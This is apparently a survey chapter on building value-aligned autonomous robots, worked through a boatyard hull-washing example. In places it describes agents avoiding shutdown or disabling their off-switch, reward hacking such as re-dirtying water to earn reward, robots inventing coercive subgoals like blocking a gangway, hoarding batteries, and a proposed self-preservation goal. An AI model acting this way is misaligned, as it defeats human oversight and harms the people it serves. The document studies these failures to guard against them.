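Rewarding a good action can backfire. If the agent in the civility game could take garbage back out of the bin, it could earn the reward again and again. Likewise, a hull washer that earned points for every litre it filtered could earn more by dirtying the water first. A penalty for each litre of dirty water that enters the harbour is safer because it depends on the state of the water.

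*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023) criticises earlier designs for treating values as labels on actions or states, and proposes treating them as goals that the agent reasons with. In a draft with the same title, these goals are permanent, and each is satisfied on a continuous scale from complete neglect to perfect compliance. A person decides which values the agent has and what each one means.

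The agents can then negotiate norms and keep those that promote their values. If the boatyard had several robots, they might agree to wash no more than two hulls per tide. Because the harbour is a commons, a norm like this could protect it better than a weight inside each robot. But the draft is a position paper that leaves the mathematics for later work, so it does not show how well the negotiations would work.

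### Several values in order of priority

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extend the embedding to a ranked list of values. The agent considers a lower value only when policies are tied on all the higher ones. The agent's own task counts as the value of "achievement", which is not allowed to rank first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues defend this assumption with the principle that the end doesn't justify the means. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) also points out the assumption.

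Their example is a simulated car that has to avoid pedestrians and bumpy areas on the way to its destination. It ranks safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. A car that pursued only its own objective would earn 10 points for achievement and collect penalties of 20 and 7.5 on the other two values. The car that learned with the calculated weights earned 6 points and no penalties.

The weights were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so safety, the most important value, had the smallest weight. This works because each violation already subtracts 10 points, whereas a step of delay subtracts 1. A reader can therefore tell little about how much a value matters from its weight without also knowing the size of the rewards, and could easily get the priorities backwards by looking only at the weights.

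Computing the hull becomes slow as values are added. In a synthetic test world with seven positions in each dimension and one dimension per value, the calculation took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and nearly 5 hours for seven. The seven-value world had more than 800,000 states, which is still small for a robot with a camera. In a harbour model, continuous quantities such as oxygen and turbidity would first have to be divided into coarse steps.

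A journal version of the work, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), shows that the car's ethical behaviour changes with the order of the values. The group has also applied the method to several agents at once, in a variation of the Gathering Game described in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026).

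Other researchers recommend keeping objectives separate for related reasons. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, present the technique as a tool for aligning AI with plural values. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests choosing policies that reach a minimum on each virtue. This would suit the boatyard better than strict priority, and the limit of 2 litres per hull is already a threshold of this kind.

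### Averages can hide a bad day

All these values are averages over many episodes. Suppose one robot lets in 1 litre per hull, and another lets in 0.5 litres on nine hulls and 5.5 on the tenth. Both average 1 litre, so a weight on litres penalises them equally. Equal penalties are fair if the dirt just adds up over the season, but not if 5.5 litres at once kills the fish near the quay.

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) tests how much this matters in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight creatures. In the "Sustainability" task, the agent may harvest 8 units of wood per episode, and each further unit counts as a violation. The other two tasks penalise killing harmless creatures and attacking hostile ones from a distance.

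They compared four ways of training:

- a fixed penalty, in some versions with the episode ending after one or more violations
- a weighted sum, with five different weights
- a penalty that adjusts during training to keep the average number of violations within a budget
- a rule that counts the agent's game score only if the episode itself stays within the budget

Singh and colleagues could not distinguish the four methods by average score or average violations. They then compared the worst tenth of episodes for agents with similar average scores and a budget of one violation. In those episodes, agents with the per-episode rule had 1.04 violations, compared with 1.14 for the adjusting penalty and 2.20 for the weighted sum. Giving the weighted-sum agents the same information about past violations did not reproduce the per-episode rule's result, so the rule itself seems to make the difference.

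This is good evidence against judging such agents by averages. Averaging is less of a problem for an ethical embedding that works as intended, because an average of zero violations means that no episode has any. The per-episode rule is most useful where some harm is unavoidable, as in the boatyard. But each training run took a billion steps, so a robot could learn this way only in a simulator.

### Penalties for changes that nobody listed

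Singh and colleagues had to write a detector for each type of violation. The hull washer's designer may list dirty water as a violation but forget the mussels on the quay wall, which the robot scrapes off with its hose. Some researchers therefore penalise side effects in general.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a penalty called relative reachability in 2018. It measures how much harder the robot has made it to reach other states of the world, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Moving a bucket incurs almost no penalty, because the robot can put it back. Scraping off the mussels incurs a larger penalty, because the robot can no longer reach any state in which they are on the wall.

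Attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, uses a set of additional goals instead of states. The robot isn't supposed to pursue these goals, but it should remain about as able to achieve them as before. For an action *a* in situation *s*, the penalty is

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the robot could still do on goal *i* after the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot scales the penalty, multiplies it by a number λ, and subtracts the result from its ordinary reward.

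Suppose one of the hull washer's additional goals is to fill a bucket with clear water. It could score 0.9 on this goal if it did nothing, 0.6 after method A, 0.87 after B and 0.84 after C, so the penalties are 0.3, 0.03 and 0.06. If λ is 100 minutes, the totals including these penalties are 50 minutes for A, 38 for B and 31 for C. The robot picks C, although nobody programmed it to count litres. But someone still had to choose λ, which plays the same role as *w*.

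The main experiment used five small grid worlds in which the agent's only listed goal was to reach a target or rescue an object. In each, it could cause an unlisted side effect: push a crate into a corner for good, bump into a person, disable its own off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet that was on its way to someone. The agent with the full penalty avoided the side effect in all five, even though the additional goals were randomly generated.

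The formula uses absolute differences because a penalty that counted only losses would miss the off-switch case. Disabling the switch makes the robot more able to achieve its goals, since nobody can then stop it.

Turner and colleagues later tried the idea in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. With one randomly generated goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects. This is encouraging for simulated worlds, but a robot with cameras in a busy harbour has far more to track, and it doesn't cause most of the changes it sees.

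### The choice of baseline

A side-effect penalty compares the world with a baseline, and each choice of baseline causes its own problems. If the baseline is the world as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to prevent any change. It might try to stop the ferry from leaving because the ferry stirs up mud. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the robot never acted, the hull is still dirty in that baseline, so the robot could collect its reward for washing the hull and then lower the penalty by smearing the dirt back on.

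Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems in their grid worlds by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this gives the robot no reason to clean up after itself. Once it has spilled dirty water, moving on to the next hull leaves the same spill as doing nothing. In a later design, they rewarded the agent for keeping possible future tasks feasible, but they still needed a baseline to stop it from interfering with changes it hadn't caused.

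These penalties can also block useful change. Suppose an oil slick has reduced the robot's score for the clear-water goal to 0.2, and skimming off the oil would raise it to 0.9. The change of 0.7 carries a penalty of 70 minutes when λ is 100, so a robot that notices the slick while washing a hull will leave it alone. Designers can start with a large λ and reduce it until the robot does useful work, as Turner and colleagues suggest. They can also penalize only decreases in score, but this removes the protection for the off-switch.

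A side-effect penalty therefore makes a robot avoid changing its surroundings, whether or not they are clean. In a clean harbour, this leads to much the same behaviour as caring about clean water, but in a polluted one the designer also needs to reward the robot for improving the water.

### Robots that are unsure what their partner wants

The partner who sets up the barrier for method C may also have wishes that the designer did not list. In an assistance game, a person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows it. The robot starts with several candidate reward functions and revises the probability of each as it watches what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

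Suppose the weight on dirty water is 5, so that B has a penalty of 37.5 and C has a penalty of 30 plus the partner's trouble. The robot thinks the partner is equally likely to be free, in which case an interruption adds 2 minutes, or in the middle of a delicate repair, in which case it adds 30. If the robot can't ask, C's penalty averages 46, so the robot uses B. If it can ask, which adds 1 minute, it will use C when the partner is free, for a penalty of 32, and B otherwise, for 37.5. The average penalty is then 35.75 including the question, so asking is worthwhile.

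The robot asks because the answer could change its decision, so it needs no rule about politeness. If it were certain that the partner was free, it would have no reason to ask and start method C straight away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that the same reasoning can make a robot let a person switch it off. If the robot is unsure whether its plan is good, and the person would stop it only when the plan is bad, the robot does at least as well by leaving the decision to the person.

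A robot can also learn preferences that nobody mentioned from the state of a room, as Rohin Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2019. If a vase is still intact in a room that people use every day, they have probably taken care not to break it. The researchers' simulated robot inferred this and walked around the vase. A hull washer could similarly infer that people want a neat row of mussel ropes under the quay left intact. But in a harbour that people have polluted for decades, it might also conclude that they don't mind the pollution.

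### When the robot misunderstands people

Assistance games depend on a model of how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. A busy partner may say "yes, I'm free" out of politeness. In the boatyard example, if a busy partner does this more than about 16% of the time and the robot treats every yes as true, asking gives worse results on average than using B without asking. The robot could allow for this politeness if somebody included it in the model.

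Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that a robot with a wrong model may also ignore a person's attempt to switch it off, because it calculates with high confidence that staying on is better. Researchers usually respond by giving the robot a wide range of possible models, so that it doesn't rule out the correct one. This helps, but more possibilities make planning harder. People's behaviour can also fit several explanations equally well. For example, someone who never complains about an interruption may be patient or may not mind it.

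A correct model isn't always enough either. In 2025 Andrew Garber and colleagues studied a version of the off-switch problem in which the person and the robot know different things. They found that a robot should sometimes avoid being switched off, even when it assists a perfectly rational person, because it has information the person lacks and can use it to increase the reward they share. A boatyard manager who sees the robot ignore the stop button can't know whether that is the right decision, which is a good reason to make the button a hard constraint.

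Planning has become more practical. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced AssistanceZero, which helps a person build structures in the game Minecraft without being told the goal. It uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals they have. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Asking a partner about a barrier is a much smaller planning problem, but a robot's wrong guess could tire or hurt its partner, which isn't a risk for Minecraft players.

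An assistance game also accounts for only the wishes of the people in it. If the partner wants to go home early and doesn't care about the harbour, a robot that serves the partner perfectly will choose method A. The fish and the people who swim on the other side of the quay can't take part in the game, so the designer still has to give the robot a separate reason to keep the water clean.

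## Robots with built-in needs and learned missions

A designer can give a robot a built-in need to keep the harbour clean. A need is a motive that stays the same whoever the robot works for, and other examples are keeping the battery charged and not hurting people. A mission is a motive that the robot acquires from a user while in service, such as washing every hull on the north quay before the weekend. Gianluca Baldassarre, Richard Duro and colleagues combine needs and missions in their purpose framework.

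Baldassarre and colleagues designed their framework for robots that set their own learning goals, an approach called open-ended learning. Such a robot explores its surroundings, finds something new or something it does badly, and practises it. Without direction, it tends to learn a little about everything but not enough about any job its owner cares about. The framework gives it direction through a purpose, defined as what people want the robot to learn, do or avoid, independently of any particular setting.

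PILLAR-Robots, a European research project, set out to build robots around this idea. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, on the European Commission's research project database CORDIS, describes the aim as robots that set their own goals from experience while meeting their users' needs. CORDIS lists food and farming, "edutainment", and unstructured industrial and retail sites as the fields for demonstrations. The target was technology readiness level 5, meaning the technology works in a realistic environment but is not yet a product. The project was due to end in September 2026, according to *intrinsic motivation*, a project list from ISTC-CNR, an Italian research institute that took part. ISTC-CNR's *PILLAR-Robots* includes an assessment of the robots' ethical, economic and legal impact among the aims.

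### From purposes to goals

The framework has three levels. At the top are human purposes, such as "one to three fruits in a container". Below them are the robot's needs and missions. Baldassarre and colleagues call both "desires", although the word implies no feeling. At the bottom are goals, which are states of a particular place. In one kitchen, the fruit purpose becomes one to three apples in a basket, and in another it becomes one to three pears in a carrier bag.

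In the boatyard, the purpose might be to keep dirty water out of the harbour. For a hull in the water, the matching goal could be a barrier surrounding the hull. In a concrete wash bay, it could be an open drain that leads to a tank. The purpose is the same in both places, so the designer only has to state it once.

The user, a yard manager, judges the harbour by looking at the water, while the robot reads a turbidity sensor. Baldassarre and colleagues want both methods to identify the same states of the world, so that whatever satisfies the robot's mission also satisfies the user's purpose. But the user's observations may be a poor guide, because a robot that perfectly matches the manager's visual judgment will still miss dissolved copper from the paint.

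### The utility function over a need

A need begins with a set of quantities that describe the robot or its surroundings. One for the robot's own condition could have three: the battery level and the state of the wheels and the gripper. A utility function *u* gives each combination of values, *n*, a number, for example between 0 and 1. The need consists of the combinations whose utility is not zero:

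need = {*n* : *u*(*n*) ≠ 0}

If the utility is negative, the robot has an avoidance need, a reason to stay away from those states. Baldassarre and colleagues think that avoidance needs are relevant to ethics. A mission has the same form, but each of its points corresponds to a point of the user's purpose and inherits its utility. If the user prefers three apples in the basket to one, the mission assigns three apples a higher utility.

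The framework separates utility functions from reward functions. A utility function usually gives a value to a state, such as a clean hull, while a reward function can also score the actions that led there. The robot can store valuable states as goals, plan towards them, and generate rewards from them, for example 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise.

Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined robot that has an energy need, a social need and a mission that starts out empty. The energy need has a positive utility only when the robot is touching a charger and its battery isn't full. For example, touching the charger has a utility of 0.7 when the battery is at 0.3 of its capacity. The social need has a utility of 1 when the robot is in a place where it perceives a smiling person, and 0 everywhere else.

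The robot makes four trips by day, when people smile at it, and four by night, when they are asleep. It sorts these experiences and learns that visiting people satisfies its social need only in the daytime. But it has no reason to stay away from them at night, because a sleeping person has a utility of 0, the same as an empty corner.

The user then gives the robot a mission to visit people by day, which adds 1 point for each visit. On two of its next four trips, the robot still visits people at night, so the user adds two more purposes. One adds up to 1 point for recharging at night, and the other subtracts 10 for visiting someone at night. A trip on which the robot does both scores −9.

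By the time the user adds the penalty, the robot has approached people at night four times. Corrections like this suit preferences that a user discovers gradually, but they come too late for anything that should not happen even once. A designer who knew that people need sleep could have given the robot a built-in need to let them sleep.

Other missions could also outweigh the penalty. If night visits earned 11 points from them, a robot that added up the points would still wake people. The social need counts smiles, but the designer presumably cares whether people enjoy the robot's company. People often smile out of politeness or because the robot has made a clumsy mistake, and the robot could learn to cause more of these smiles.

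### Strict priority or weights in the boatyard

A robot with several needs and missions has to decide which comes first. Baldassarre and colleagues describe both a strict order, in which some desires must be satisfied before others influence behaviour, and softer arrangements that balance them. In their example of a strict order, a robot cleans a house but must fully satisfy its need not to hurt people or damage objects.

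The hull washer can use either. Suppose it has two drives. A drive is a number that measures how urgent an unmet need or mission is, and it is zero when the need or mission is met. The water drive is max(0, litres − 0.5), so it is zero when half a litre or less of dirty water reaches the harbour. The delay drive is the delay in minutes divided by 10.

| Method | Water drive | Delay drive | Total with equal weights |
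|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| B | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 2.5 | **3.0** |

With strict priority for water, the robot picks B, the only method that brings the water drive to zero. With equal weights, it picks C, because an extra half litre adds a smaller penalty than ten extra minutes.

Under strict priority, the robot would choose B even if it took all day. This is appropriate when the higher need is someone's safety, and Dennis and colleagues' version of the consequence engine protects people in the same way. It makes less sense when only half a litre of water is at stake. With a standard of 0.1 litres, the robot would never start, just as it stood still when the governor vetoed all three methods.

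A less extreme version only requires the higher-priority desire to reach a certain level. If the designer decides that a water drive of 0.5 is good enough, the order of priority has the same effect as the governor's 1-litre cap, and the robot chooses C.

Weights allow a gradual trade-off, but the designer still has to choose *w*, as in the first comparison of costs. A weighted drive also sets a point at which the robot has done enough and, like a hard constraint, gives it no reason to do better than that.

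Priorities can change with the situation. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest, for example, giving safety needs more importance when children or animals are around. They recommend changing only the priority of one desire relative to another and keeping the utility functions fixed, since those describe which states satisfy a desire. When people are swimming off the quay, the hull washer could triple the weight on the water drive. Half a litre would still count as clean enough, but missing that standard would matter more. The totals would become 15.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 4.0 for C, so the washer would switch to B.

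They also mention a more flexible scheme in which the robot picks one desire at a time at random, favouring those with higher priority. Softmax, a common formula for this, makes each desire's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its priority. If water has priority 2 and speed has priority 1, the robot attends to water on about 73% of hulls, where it uses B, and to speed on the other 27%, where it uses A. This lets in about 1.7 litres per hull on average, whereas using C every time would let in only 1 litre. Random selection may help a robot decide what to practise next, but it is a poor way to protect a harbour because the robot ignores the water completely on about a quarter of hulls.

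Romero, Bellas and Duro, members of the same group, had already treated the balancing problem as a question of how to design a robot's motives well in *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose*. Their typical examples are robots that interact freely with people and robots that work among other robots in changing conditions. In both cases, the designer cannot predict which drives will compete.

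### Turning a spoken wish into a drive

Most boatyard managers would say "don't make a mess of the harbour" rather than write max(0, litres − 0.5), so someone or something has to translate. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, October 2026) uses large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, for this translation. The models write the robot's missions and drives but do not control its movements. A separate architecture with its own learning process works out how to satisfy the missions and drives.

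The user speaks or types a request and can add a picture of the desired result, which a separate model describes. The first language model rewrites the request as a precise description. If anything is unclear, it asks questions until the user confirms the description. The robot also has a built-in "alignment need", whose drive motivates it to keep asking. In an assistance game, by contrast, a robot asks only when the answer could change its decision.

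A second model breaks the description into missions, each with a weight. A third model writes a drive for each mission as a line of Python code. The drive must rise smoothly as the robot gets further from the desired state, and reach zero only when the mission is complete.

One of the test purposes was to put a red apple on the right side of a table and a green apple on the left. For holding the red apple, the drive was

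|gripper − 1| + |*x*(robot) − *x*(apple)| + |*y*(robot) − *y*(apple)|

The gripper value is 1 when the robot is holding something. If the hand is empty and 0.3 away from the apple in one direction and 0.2 in the other, the drive is 1.5. It falls to 1 when the hand reaches the apple and to 0 when the robot grasps it. The drive for placing the apple is max(0, 0.5 − *x*(apple)), which is zero once the apple has crossed the middle of the table. This has the same form as the hull washer's water drive.

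The four missions had weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues describe the weights as each mission's importance, but here they rise in the order in which the robot should do the missions. The robot needs an ordering like this because its drives can't all be zero at once. One hand cannot hold both apples when they belong on opposite sides of the table, and once the robot has put them down, both drives for holding them are above zero again.

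A value such as clean water does not fit into this sequence, because the robot must uphold it at every step. If a language model treated clean water as another step, the value's weight would depend on its position in the sequence. A designer could avoid this by keeping clean water among the needs and using missions only for the work.

### How well the translation worked

For the main test, the researchers wrote 45 ambiguous requests, 15 for each of three purposes: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders from largest to smallest. One request was to place the apples "where they belong". The researchers wrote the requests to imitate people with no expertise, so the test doesn't show how such people would talk to the robot or answer its questions.

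The researchers compared each final description with an ideal one written by hand, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical meaning and 0 for unrelated texts. The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Dialogue with the user raised the scores to high and stable levels for all three purposes, with or without a picture. Pictures mainly shortened the dialogue, which took about 3 rounds on average with a picture and 4.5 without one. Some conversations without a picture took as many as 11 rounds.

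When the model had to interpret the request without asking questions, a picture improved the description but did not make it reliable. This is good evidence for letting a robot ask questions. The score is a rougher measure, because it compares whole texts and can be high even if one important word is wrong. For example, "visit people at night" and "do not visit people at night" share nearly all their words, but a robot with an avoidance mission must distinguish between them.

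An expert then judged whether the missions and drives were valid. Far more missions were valid with dialogue than without it. The drives for sorting the cylinders were also very good, but 6 of the 15 stacking cases had invalid drives. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues trace these failures to descriptions that were still ambiguous after the dialogue, so a user can confirm a description that sounds right and still get a robot with an invalid drive.

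When a description was precise, the models wrote essentially the same valid drives each time, but they often wrote different ones when it was ambiguous. A robot could therefore generate its drives several times and check with the user if the results differed. This would not catch a misunderstanding that the models repeat each time.

Finally, the researchers ran the complete system on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. In ten runs of 50 trials each, it consistently reached the goal in 3 or 4 steps, close to the minimum possible from the objects' starting positions. The drives guided it to the right sequence of actions more directly than the researchers would expect from curiosity alone.

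All the test purposes involved handling objects, and none was ethical or environmental. A purpose such as "Don't make a mess of the harbour" would be harder for the model because the robot doesn't already perceive mess as a number, as it does an apple's position, and a person can't see at a glance whether the purpose has been met. None of the requests tested a conflict between a user's mission and a designer's need either, although the model that writes missions receives a list of the robot's needs.

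The language models have information about what the robot can sense, and they are supposed to reply that a purpose is impossible if it exceeds the robot's abilities. A hull washer without a sensor in the water should refuse the mission, which is better than accepting a clean-water weight that has no effect. But a language model might instead write a drive based on something the robot can measure, such as how long the nozzle is open, and the manager would have to read the Python code to notice.

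### Alignment, grounding and competence

In the latest version of the purpose framework, Baldassarre and colleagues divide the problem of keeping a self-directed robot useful and safe into four parts: choosing between purposes, matching the robot's purposes to people's, turning abstract purposes into goals in a particular place, and learning the skills to reach those goals. They define alignment formally for several cases and prove conditions under which it holds. These conditions specify what a designer has to achieve, but the scenarios are hypothetical, so the proofs don't show that any robot has met them.

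The designer can match the robot's purpose to the user's by building it in as a need, or the robot can infer a mission from examples. If someone shows the hull washer three examples of a clean harbour, all at high tide, it may wrongly conclude that people like high tides. The robot and the user can also share a purpose in ordinary language, as in the October study. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that the two may still interpret the same sentence differently, because language is ambiguous and partly subjective.

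How much has to match depends on what the user wants. Sometimes the robot only needs to find one state that fulfils the purpose and reach it reliably. A manager who wants a clean hull, for example, doesn't mind which of several clean results the robot learns to produce. In other cases, the user wants the robot to master every such state, or as many as possible, because the assignments will come later.

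Avoidance is a stricter standard than the first. A robot that has learned one way to avoid polluting the harbour may still be capable of polluting it in many ways. The robot must recognise every state it should avoid, including states that never came up in training.

Turning a purpose into a local goal is easiest when the purpose mentions objects. Baldassarre and colleagues suggest that a robot told to sort fruit into containers could use computer vision to find both, then imagine an arrangement that fits the description. Computer vision can't find "harm to the harbour" in the same way. Somebody has to define the phrase using measurements, such as a volume in litres, an oxygen level or a count of dead mussels, and the right measurements may differ between a tidal harbour and a lake.

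Skill matters because a robot can have the right goal and still fail to reach it. Suppose the hull washer knocks over the barrier on one hull in five when it uses method C, letting 5 litres escape each time. The average water drive for C rises from 0.5 to 1.3, which raises its total from 3.0 to 3.8. With equal weights, method B is now the better choice at 3.5, but a robot that overestimated its own skill would keep choosing C.

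Teams of robots add a difficulty, because each robot may pursue only part of the user's purpose. If twelve hull washers each treat a release of half a litre as zero, together they can release 6 litres at once while every robot's water drive stays at zero. At least one of the robots, or the system that coordinates them, needs a drive that responds to the total released.

### Why self-generated goals need an ethical basis

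Concern about robots that create their own goals predates the purpose framework. In 2020 Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman argued that open-ended AI has its own safety problem, which is whether anyone can control its creativity productively and predictably. A designer can check assigned tasks before delivery but not the goals a robot will invent later, so any ethical limits have to apply to the process that creates those goals.

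A need for novelty can be enough to make a robot cause trouble. Suppose the hull washer has this need, and its spray hits a gull's nest on the quay. The birds scatter, call and circle, which the robot has never perceived before. The nest now has a high utility, and the robot may return to practise spraying it. Nobody assigned this goal, but it contradicts no mission, and the designer forgot to include animals among the things the robot should not disturb.

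A robot can also invent a mission because it helps with another one. Baldassarre and colleagues allow for this, though they note that it requires powerful and flexible algorithms. Method C depends on a human partner, so the hull washer could form a mission to keep its partner close to the quay. It might learn to ask the partner politely to stay, or it might learn that blocking the gangway works better.

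A separate governor could veto both actions, but somebody would have to foresee nests and gangways and write rules for them. A robot with an avoidance need would also have to recognise disturbed animals, so the need saves no work there. It may still be better, because it can influence what the robot learns. With only a governor, the robot would keep proposing to spray the nest, because the nest would still be one of its goals.

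Whether an avoidance need prevents this depends on how the robot chooses its goals. In the imagined scenario with the sleeping people, the robot stores a state as a possible goal if the state has positive utility for any one of its desires. A nest that scored well for novelty would therefore become a goal, whatever its score for disturbing animals. To exclude the nest, the robot would have to check its ethical needs before storing the goal and again before practising it.

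Giving a robot strict ethical needs from the start can stop it from learning. A robot that must never risk damaging an object may never pick one up, and so never learn to handle a cup gently. Designers can relax this need in a simulator, or in a room full of plastic cups. They then have to decide when the robot is skilled enough to practise near people, and a robot that sets its own learning goals will keep finding new things to practise.

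## Robots whose motivation includes the state of their human partners

An animal must keep its temperature, water and energy within certain limits to survive, a process called homeostasis. Some researchers think that a machine will care about anything only if it has a similar need, and that its care could then extend to the people it works with.

### A body with something at stake

Intelligent machines usually pursue their designers' goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio (2019), who study the brain and emotion, argue that in an unpredictable world a machine should have a higher goal of its own, to preserve itself. They propose robots that regulate their own condition, and draw on soft robotics, which builds robots from flexible materials. Some of these materials can detect damage or repair themselves. The robots could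 then evaluate their behaviour by how it affects their bodies.

Robots with needs of this type already exist. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a NAO robot simulated energy and hydration, with red balls on the floor as food and green balls as drink. Its energy and hydration deficits each rose steadily from 20, and the robot "died" if either reached 100, which took 3 minutes and 20 seconds without food or drink. One bite or sip offset 25 seconds of the rise in the matching deficit.

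The robot chose what to do by comparing the strengths of its motivations:

motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The cue is the apparent size of the nearest ball of the right colour, and α sets how much the cue matters. Suppose the robot has a hunger deficit of 40 and a thirst deficit of 50, and sees only a red ball, with a cue of 0.5. If α is 1, hunger scores 60 and thirst 50, so the robot eats. If α is 0.2, hunger scores only 44, so the robot looks for a drink. A simulated pleasure hormone raised α. Lewis and Cañamero found that pleasure helped the robot survive and made its behaviour more flexible, even when it was unrelated to meeting a need.

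This robot had something at stake, at least in simulation, but both of its needs related only to itself, and concern for others requires a further step.

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, propose that a robot learn concern for others from experience. In their basic scenario, a robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out. The robot should register the harm, work out who caused it, and then reproach the attacker or get in the way. To do this, it needs values that come from its own simulated physiology, and it has to learn from other people's reactions what is good or bad for them.

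Four numbers describe the robot's emotions. Hope is the expectation of something good, fear is the expectation of something bad, frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief follows when the bad thing doesn't happen. Hope and relief count as positive, fear and frustration as negative. Shame works like fear of contempt or ridicule, and pride works like hope for praise.

A robot like this could learn a rule that nobody wrote down, such as not to spray water near people's faces. But it would learn only from what the people around it react to. If everyone in the boatyard shrugs when dirty water runs into the harbour, the robot would not learn to expect blame for it. The paper is also an untested outline, so it leaves open whether a robot could acquire all the abilities it lists.

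### Seeing a partner's hunger and being affected by it

A more direct method is to put the partner's need into the robot's own drive. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested this with simulated agents that learn by reinforcement. An agent earns a reward whenever its drive falls:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

Here β is a fixed scale. The first test was based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food to each other through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other agent, the partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy level is either High or Low. At every step, an agent at High drops to Low with a probability of 10% unless it is fed, and the episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

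Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor:

- **No empathy:** it responds only to its own energy.
- **Cognitive empathy:** it also observes the partner's energy, but its drive stays the same.
- **Affective empathy:** it can't observe the partner's energy, but half of the partner's drive counts towards its own.
- **Full empathy:** it observes the partner's energy and also has the partner's drive in its own.

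Only agents with affective or full empathy learned to pass food reliably and keep both partners alive. With affective empathy alone, the agent that had the food passed it very often, because it couldn't tell when its partner was hungry. With full empathy, it was more likely to pass food when its partner was hungry.

Seeing the partner's hunger wasn't enough to make passing the food worthwhile. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. Suppose the possessor is High and the partner is Low. If the possessor passes the food, it has a 10% risk of becoming Low, which raises its expected drive by about 0.29. Without coupling, nothing offsets that increase. With coupling, passing the food also lowers the possessor's drive by half the 2.95 difference between Low and High, or about 1.47, which makes it worthwhile.

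The partner's death doesn't change this. An uncoupled possessor that eats at every step stays High, so its drive stops changing and it earns no further reward. It therefore loses nothing when the episode ends. Cognitive empathy fails in this game almost directly because of how the reward is defined, so the game illustrates the distinction more than it tests it.

Yoshida and Man then tried two worlds where the agents could move. In one, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to a trapped partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and each had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that left it unable to move. An injured agent had about 300 steps before its energy ran out, and only the other agent could bring it food. Again, agents learned to help only when their drives were coupled.

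The result in the field is more informative because both agents were vulnerable and could have gained from rescuing each other, yet mutual dependence alone did not lead them to do so. This result covers only one learning algorithm and one type of reward, and agents trained with another algorithm might have learned to rescue each other. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) reported the same pattern in an earlier version of these simulations.

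In the boatyard, the hull washer could add half of its partner's fatigue to its own drives. With equal weights on water and delay, method B had a total of 3.5 and method C, which needs the partner, had 3.0. If the partner is rested and setting up the barrier produces a fatigue drive of 0.2, C rises to 3.1, which is still below B, so the robot uses C. If the partner is exhausted and the fatigue drive is 1.5, C rises to 3.75 and the robot uses B.

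Mathematically, this is the earlier penalty for the partner's trouble, except that it now changes with the partner's condition. This gives the robot a reason to bring the partner a drink or postpone the barrier, because either action would lower its own drive.

### A target that the robot can overshoot

A homeostatic goal also limits how much of something the robot should seek. In the row of five positions, each agent's energy could range from −1 to 1, with an ideal value of 0, and its drive was the square of its energy. A meal added 0.1, and β was 100. Leaving aside the small amount of energy used in each step, feeding the partner at different levels would have earned a possessor with full empathy these rewards:

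| Partner's energy before the meal | Energy after | Possessor's reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.3 | 3.5 |
| −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −3.5 |

The homeostatic robot's goal is bounded, because beyond a certain point more of the same thing makes its score worse. It therefore has a reason to stop serving meals when somebody has finished eating, whereas a robot that earned a point for every meal would keep serving them. Several such goals also restrain each other. As the robot's energy improves, each further improvement adds less to its score, and it soon has more to gain by attending to its partner.

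A bounded goal is safer than an instruction to maximise, but the bound applies only to the target. A robot that plans far ahead could still go to extremes to make sure it stays on target. If the hull washer only has to keep its battery near 80%, it might hoard every spare battery in the yard in case of a power cut. To prevent this, the designer also has to limit how much effort the robot puts into being certain, or make it give some weight to other people's use of the batteries.

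### Reading a partner's state from the outside

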